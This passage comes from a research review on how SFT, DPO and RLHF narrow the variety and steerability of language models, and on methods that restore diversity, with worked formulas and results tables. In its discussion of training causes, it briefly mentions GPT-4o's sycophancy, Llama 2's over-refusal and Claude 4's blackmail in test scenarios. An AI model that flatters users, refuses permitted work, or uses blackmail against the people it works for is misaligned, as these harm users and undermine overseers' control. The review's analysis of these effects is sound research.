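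| β | Picks the rewarded side by default | Free-form steerability | Probability on the two letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 4.31 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 4.56 | 20% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 5.38 | 41% |

As expected, a weaker penalty moved the default further, and in multiple-choice tests it also made steerability fall faster. But free-form steerability was lowest under the stronger penalties, which should have kept the model closest to where it started. The low probabilities on the letters suggest that the model drifted in ways the penalty didn't measure. To avoid sampling, the researchers computed the reward and the penalty only over the two options, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one, so nothing in the calculation stopped the model from drifting in everything else it might write. An ordinary KL penalty covers the model's whole output, so these runs are probably weak evidence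 of how free-form steerability depends on β in ordinary RLHF.

Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred option on a random quarter of the training questions. At β = 0.001, the model picked the majority side by default on 93% of questions, about the same as the 92% with unanimous labels. The minority preference was mostly lost before reinforcement learning began, because the reward model learned the majority's side as a general rule and applied it even to new questions. With a 55–45 split, the reward model barely separated the two sides, and the model picked the majority side by default on 70% of questions.

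### Cannot recognise, or will not say

When a model fails to express a requested view, it may be unable to identify the answer that expresses that view, or it may identify the answer but refuse to give it. Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to distinguish these cases. Recognition and steerability fell together during training, and recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. On a smaller number, the model identified the right answer but did not give it. Dierking and colleagues concluded that inability explains more of the loss in steerability than refusal does.

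They then trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions. After a few updates, steerability recovered to 95%, while the default mostly stayed where SFT had put it. The quick recovery suggests that SFT had made the ability inaccessible rather than erasing it. But the repair was uneven across the 12 runs. In one, the trained side's share of default answers dropped to 35%, and in another, only 21% of the free-form answers were valid.

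The test doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations, because a model that had learned to pick one side's option in any two-option question would fail both tests, whatever it understood. The written answers that still leaned towards the requested side are consistent with that explanation. Recognition also isn't necessary for steering. Before training, Llama followed both sides on 88% of questions but recognised both on only 76%, so on at least 12% it followed a view it had failed to identify.

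Results from a second dataset further weaken the link between steerability and recognition. The researchers repeated the SFT experiment on political survey questions, where the two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Training on recognition questions still raised steerability to 66%. Some of this gain may come from practice in reading the prompts, because the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording.

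### Stance-distribution matching

Recognition training leaves the default collapsed. To control the default itself, Dierking and colleagues proposed adding a second penalty to the RLHF objective. The developer chooses a target distribution q, which says how often each perspective should appear. Write p for the shares that the model actually produces:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π, ρ) − γ × KL(p, q)

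The new coefficient γ sets how strongly training pulls the mix of perspectives towards the target. At the optimum, the share of each perspective s is a compromise between its share under ordinary RLHF and its target share:

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α, where α = γ/(β + γ).

Suppose ordinary RLHF would recommend coffee 98% of the time and tea 2%, and the developer wants an even split. With β and γ both at 0.1, α is 0.5 and the shares become about 88% coffee and 12% tea. Raising γ to 0.9 changes them to 60% and 40%.

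As β approaches zero, ordinary RLHF eliminates any perspective with a lower reward. With the second penalty, that perspective keeps a share that depends on the target and on the gap in reward between the best answers on each side, divided by γ. With an even target and γ = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 leaves the weaker side with 27% of answers, but a gap of 1 leaves it with about one in 22,000. The penalty therefore preserves a meaningful share only when γ is large enough relative to the reward gap.

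Within each perspective, the optimum keeps exactly the distribution of answers that RLHF would have produced. The method can restore tea as a recommendation, but it will not add new ways to recommend tea if RLHF has left only one.

The practical version is called stance-distribution matching. One language model identifies which prompts involve the chosen value, and another rates each sampled answer on a scale between the two sides. Estimating the mix for each prompt would take many samples, so the method pools the ratings from all relevant prompts and penalises the distance between their distribution and the target. Pooling weakens the guarantee, because a model could meet an even target by always recommending a fixed itinerary for half of all trips and always a flexible one for the other half. Anyone who repeated a question would then get the same recommendation every time.

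In two preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method raised the reward on one value dimension while moving the answers on another closer to their target. Dierking and colleagues left open whether the method also preserves steerability.

### Does RLHF generalise worse than other training?

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF did better than SFT on unfamiliar prompts, most clearly when the prompts differed most from the training data. Dierking and colleagues found that RLHF did worse than SFT on a different measure, free-form steerability. With the same starting model and questions, final steerability was 5.85 after SFT and between 4.30 and 5.50 after RLHF, depending on β. The narrow form of their KL penalty may have caused part of that difference. Even if it did not, the two findings could both be true, because a model may summarise unfamiliar articles well and still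 be bad at voicing a view it was trained against.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved an upper bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible policy. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts halve it. The proof assumes that the reward is linear and known exactly, and that the training prompts come to cover the features that matter in new ones. Safety data consisting almost entirely of chat doesn't meet the coverage condition for agentic tasks, and collecting more chat would not help. The proof does not compare RLHF with SFT.

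GPT-4o's sycophancy is the failure in this period most clearly due to human feedback, though OpenAI blamed a combination of changes. The missing risk warnings that Han reported came from SFT, and the refusals that Barzdukas and colleagues reported came from an artificial SFT stage followed by reinforcement learning on correct answers. The cause of Llama 2's over-refusal has not been identified. Default collapse and steerability loss appeared under SFT, DPO and RLHF alike, which suggests that the cause was the one-sided training signal all three shared. Kutasov and colleagues blamed Claude 4's blackmail mainly on a lack of suitable training, which removing RLHF would not have fixed. Training on a few million tokens of well-reasoned advice nearly fixed the problem in the scenarios they tested.

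## Methods that restore diversity and what they cost, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have tried to restore variety by changing the objective, the rewards, the prompts and the training data, mostly on models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. If they can restore it without losing the quality or safety gained from alignment training, the particular training method caused the loss of variety, rather than alignment training as such.

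### Splitting the KL penalty

One early remedy was to replace the reverse KL with another divergence. Wang, Jiang and colleagues tried several with DPO in 2023. According to the summary in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the least diversity, while the forward KL gave the most diversity but lower accuracy.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, kept the reverse KL but separated its two parts:

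KL(π, ρ) = −Σ π(y) log ρ(y) + Σ π(y) log π(y) = H(π, ρ) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the model in training. H(π, ρ) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model writes text that is improbable under the reference model. The ordinary penalty gives both parts the weight β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, α:

objective = average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, ρ)

When α equals β, this is the ordinary objective. Otherwise the optimum is

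π*(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α).

The practical version changes DPO slightly, multiplying the trained model's log-ratio between two answers by α and the reference model's by β.

In an earlier example, 60% of raters preferred coffee to tea, but the reference model suggested tea 99% of the time. With α and β both at 1, the optimum still suggests tea about 98.5% of the time. If β drops to 0.1 while α stays at 1, the reference model's 99-to-1 ratio shrinks to about 1.6 to 1, and the optimum suggests tea about 51% of the time. But lowering β also makes bad text more likely. A nonsensical answer that is a million times less probable than a good one under the reference model becomes only about four times less probable before the reward is applied, so any further reduction has to come from the reward.

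Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with Soft Preference Learning, setting β to 0.1 and varying α from 0.1 to 1.1. They compared these models with an ordinary DPO model sampled at higher temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave the better trade-off in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. In six of the nine, it also beat DPO combined with sampling rules that discard improbable tokens.

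Quality still fell as α rose, though the text never became mostly nonsense. The formula predicts worse text than this at the highest settings, so training probably stopped well short of the optimum.

On maths problems, the gain from Soft Preference Learning depended on how many attempts the model had. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school maths problems, Soft Preference Learning needed 84 samples to match DPO's result with 128. The method is slightly worse for a user who wants one answer, and it helps only where something can check many answers.

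On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the DPO model was worse calibrated than the SFT model it started from. Models with a larger α were better calibrated than both, and about as accurate as the DPO model. The miscalibration therefore seems to come from DPO's usual settings rather than from preference data in general.

With only two options and a nearly flat reference, α = 1 would reproduce the raters' split, but Slocum and colleagues got their best results at smaller values. They suggest that exaggerating the majority view somewhat is useful because part of the disagreement between raters is error. Raters in their dataset disagreed 37% of the time.

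### Rewarding rare good answers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues developed mainly at Meta, leaves the DPO objective alone and changes the pairs it learns from:

1. Sample a pool of answers to a prompt and score each with a reward model.
2. Put the answers near the top of the reward range in one group and those near the bottom in another. A threshold sets how wide each group is.
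3. Take the most unusual answer from the top group as the preferred one, and the most common answer from the bottom group as the rejected one.
4. Train on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

"Unusual" can mean improbable under the model, made up of words that are rare in the pool, or picked out by another language model.

Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job, in a fixed format. The untrained model called more than 10% of these people Astrid. The researchers drew 10,000 descriptions from each model and reported the number of different values as a share of valid descriptions. This share overstates the diversity of a model with few valid outputs, because repeats build up as a sample grows. The last column of the table therefore gives a count, calculated by multiplying the share by the number of valid descriptions and averaged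 over the three attributes. "Online" training draws new answers from the model as it learns.

| Model | Valid | Different values, share of valid | Different values, count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.5% | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| DPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | about 2,000 |
| Online DPO | 100.0% | 8.5% | about 850 |
| DivPO | 98.7% | 45.0% | about 4,400 |
| Online DivPO | 99.8% | 54.1% | about 5,400 |

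Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the number of distinct usable descriptions, although their share fell. Only online DPO reduced the number. Raters' tastes cannot explain that loss, because every valid description earned the same reward. DivPO did much better than both, and a separate reward model scored its descriptions about as highly as the others.

DivPO lost more reward in creative writing. When the task was to list five words for a story with a given title, its lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's at one threshold, but their reward was 6.4% lower. The original Llama model then wrote a paragraph from each list. The paragraphs based on DivPO's lists had only 15% more unique words than those based on DPO's, and about 2% lower reward. By this count, much of the variety in the lists did not carry over to the paragraphs.

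DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning) includes diversity in the reward. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each prompt and used a classifier to judge whether each pair meant the same thing. They measured an answer's diversity as the share of the other answers that differed from it in meaning, then multiplied this by the answer's quality to get its reward.

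Suppose a model writes four jokes. Three are near-duplicates with a quality of 0.9 each, and the fourth is different, with a quality of 0.6. A joke's diversity is the share of the other three jokes that it differs from, so each duplicate has a diversity of 1/3 and the fourth has a diversity of 1. A joke's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward.

| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Quality × diversity | Advantage, quality alone | Advantage, combined |
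|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three duplicates | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.3 | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| The different one | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.225 | +0.225 |

Multiplying by diversity reverses the direction of training. The different joke would score highest with any quality above 0.3, so the method can also promote clearly worse answers. If all four jokes were duplicates, every diversity score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

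Li and colleagues trained Llama models on 10,000 real chat requests. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval and the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 44.6% | 2.95 |
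| GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

This is strong evidence that GRPO's quality did not depend on its narrowing, since DARLING improved on it in both measures at both model sizes. However, some of DARLING's quality gain came from dropping a step in which GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards. Without that step, plain GRPO's win rate at 8 billion parameters rose to 52.6%, less than three points behind DARLING, but its number of distinct answers rose only to 2.28.

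DARLING's diversity figures may be somewhat too high, because the classifier in its reward was trained on the same human labels as the one NoveltyBench uses to count distinct answers. On a set of hard prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 31.1% with DARLING and 33.9% with GRPO, a difference within the margins of error.

A published example shows a drawback that these scores don't measure. A user asked for one suggestion of where to shop for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it named Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, but it added a long justification each time.

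DARLING also helped with competition maths, where a program checked the answers. Compared with GRPO, it raised pass@1 by 3.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 for a 14-billion-parameter one, and pass@128 by 7.6 and 10.2 points respectively. When the researchers rewarded unusual word sequences instead of using the classifier, the smaller model learned to switch languages or to remark on how difficult the problem was, and its pass@1 fell below GRPO's.

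Both methods partly resemble Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, which raises the reward of good answers that are rare under the reference model. DARLING compares answers by meaning instead of probability, so paraphrases don't count as variety.

### Giving the model something to vary

Other researchers give the model an explicit choice to make before it answers. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, wanted SFT to teach a model how to answer without narrowing what it chooses to write about. Their method starts in pretraining:

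1. Another model adds short tags to each passage of the pretraining text, such as its topic, location and the people in it. The new model learns to predict the tags as well as the text.
2. During SFT, each example answer also has tags, but training ignores errors in predicting them. The model learns to write an answer that fits the tags without learning the narrow range of topics in the SFT data.
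3. In use, the model first writes tags and then an answer that follows them. Software removes the tags.

For a story beginning "Once upon a time", one such model chose Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein.

Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch and measured the entropy of story features such as genre, location and the main character's name.

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Share of the loss avoided |
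|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

At the largest size, average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without. The method also gave more diversity at the same judged story quality. SFT can therefore keep most of a base model's variety in subject matter, which supports Karouzos and colleagues' view that the SFT data causes much of the loss. In a further experiment on synthetic stories, restricting the topics in the training data narrowed the output of ordinary SFT models but affected the tagged models much less.

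Adding tags only during SFT gave the 1-billion-parameter model a score of 7.06, closer to ordinary SFT than to the full method, which also adds them during pretraining. A developer with an existing base model would therefore have to repeat at least some of the pretraining. The experiments ended with SFT, so they do not show whether the variety would remain after RLHF.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, started from existing base models and changed the SFT data. They collected more than 90 tasks with no single right answer, such as predicting one person's survey responses, writing poems in a given form or drawing numbers from a distribution. Each training example contains a description of the task followed by several outputs from the same source in random order. The model learns to predict the outputs but not the description. It has only the description when it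 predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. It can then adjust its later predictions to the outputs it has already seen.

The researchers then drew 100 answers to each of 22 new tasks and counted the distinct valid ones. The figures are averages over Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Description only | Description and three examples |
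|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Developer's assistant version | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 49.2 |

With examples in the prompt, the base models already produced more than twice as many usable answers as the assistants. Spectrum Tuning mainly removed the need for those examples.

The method did not produce a full assistant. On standard capability tests, the models did about as well as the base models and generally worse than the assistant versions. People also judged the Gemma model's answers to two sets of chat prompts. On one set, it gave more valid, distinct answers than either the base model with examples or the assistant version. On the other, which contained more specific requests, it did no better than the base model with examples and often failed to follow instructions such as "In five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggested that giving the single best chat answer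 and covering many answers may be fundamentally in conflict, and that developers might need a separate model for each.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes training one model to give either a varied set of answers or one ordinary answer. Its method, MoDA, adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the instructions, which a developer can leave out to get the ordinary answer. During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, and reinforcement learning rewards each answer for its quality and for its distance from the most similar of the other five. An answer earns the diversity reward only if its quality passes a threshold, which depends on how well five answers from the original model scored on the same prompt. Training also penalises excessive length, formatting tricks and switching languages.

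When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades and the trained model gave 40. But more varied answers can fit the request less well. When a user asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six roles named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Few readers would expect to find *The Night Fire* on such a list, and the recurrence of "night" in the titles suggests that the roles' answers had become repetitive in a new way.

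### The same model, four ways

Most of these results cannot be ranked together, because unique words, story entropy and distinct answers are on different scales and the starting models differ in size and training. *Forty Shades of Blue* comes closest to a common test, because it applies three of the methods to Qwen3-8B. The table shows its results when the model answers without written reasoning. Distance is the average difference between embeddings on NoveltyBench, and accuracy is the average over seven general benchmarks.

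| Method | Distance | NoveltyBench quality | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.224 | 4.58 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, original prompts | 0.335 | 4.00 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, MoDA's prompts | 0.281 | 5.24 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.380 | 4.87 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.470 | 5.47 | 73.2% |

DivPO increased variety more than DARLING did here, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found with Llama. In both studies the researchers' own method ranked first, as often happens when a team tunes its own method more carefully than its rivals'. MoDA also has an advantage on the first measure because its reward is based on embedding distance.

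The gains in accuracy are hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the other starting models, scored 16% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It must often have failed to answer in the required format, so some of MoDA's improvement over the starting models may come from better formatting.

The trade-off was clearer with written reasoning switched on. MoDA's distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On prompts from Jiang and colleagues' collection, the distance reached 0.91, above the 0.8 to 0.9 they had found between answers to unrelated requests. Some of MoDA's answers may have drifted from what the user asked, though the embedding models may not be comparable. The quality figure for those prompts is the benchmark accuracy of the model's ordinary mode, so it does not measure the quality of the varied answers.

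### Fine-tuning on the answers to be matched

All these methods push towards more variety, which is the wrong direction for a model that already varies too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses plain SFT on real answers from the people whose variety the model should match. It measures variety by C, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt agree. Write p for the target distribution, q for the fitted model and b for the average difference between q and p over repeated training runs. The expected gap in C is then

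variance of q + Σ b² + 2 Σ p × b.

The first two terms can only make the model too repetitive, but the third can have either sign. Suppose people answer a question yes 80% of the time, so that C is 0.68. A model that says yes half the time has a squared term of 0.18 and a third term of −0.36, so its C is 0.18 too low. If the model says yes 95% of the time instead, the terms are 0.045 and 0.18, so its C is about 0.23 too high. SFT has no built-in tendency to make C too low or too high.

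The gap also can't exceed the square root of KL(p, q), so a model that fits the target closely must have nearly the right amount of variety. If the KL is 0.01, C is off by at most 0.1.

The researchers tested this on four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and three opinion surveys. After about 3,000 examples, the median collision ratio, which compares the model's C with people's, stayed within 10% of the ideal value of 1 for every model and survey. On programming problems, all four models moved closer to 1, two from above and two from below. But training on a small dataset could make the ratio worse. Early in training, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose from close to 1 to 2.22 before recovering.

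A model can match the amount of variety without matching the opinions. One that said yes 20% of the time would also have a C of 0.68. Like stance-distribution matching, the method needs someone to choose a target, but it also needs thousands of examples of that target. That is practical for surveys, but much less so for every request a chatbot might receive.

### Safety, scale and use

The experiments on these methods tested creativity, maths, knowledge and the ability to match opinions. Only those on Verbalized Sampling, which changes just the prompt, tested whether a model still refused harmful requests, and the method barely changed refusals. Sorensen and colleagues ask whether companies can offer models that follow a wide range of distributions "while maintaining safety constraints", but leave the question open.

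DARLING's reward can favour a harmful answer over a refusal. Suppose seven of eight answers to a dangerous request are similar refusals with a quality of 0.9, and the eighth complies and scores 0.2. Each refusal differs from only one of the seven other answers, so its reward is 0.9/7, or about 0.13. The harmful answer differs from all seven and keeps its full 0.2, so training makes it more likely. A quality threshold like MoDA's would block the diversity reward in this case if the reward model scored the harmful answer below the threshold. Developers could also apply the diversity reward only to harmless prompts. There is little evidence yet for either safeguard.

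The largest model in these experiments is DARLING's 70-billion-parameter Llama. The others have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants of 2026. Researchers at Meta developed DivPO and DARLING, and most of Springer's co-authors work at Apple, but the results come from research models, not a released assistant. DARLING would be among the easier methods to adopt, because it changes the reward in a stage that most developers already run. The annotation method would be the hardest, because it has to begin before the base model exists.
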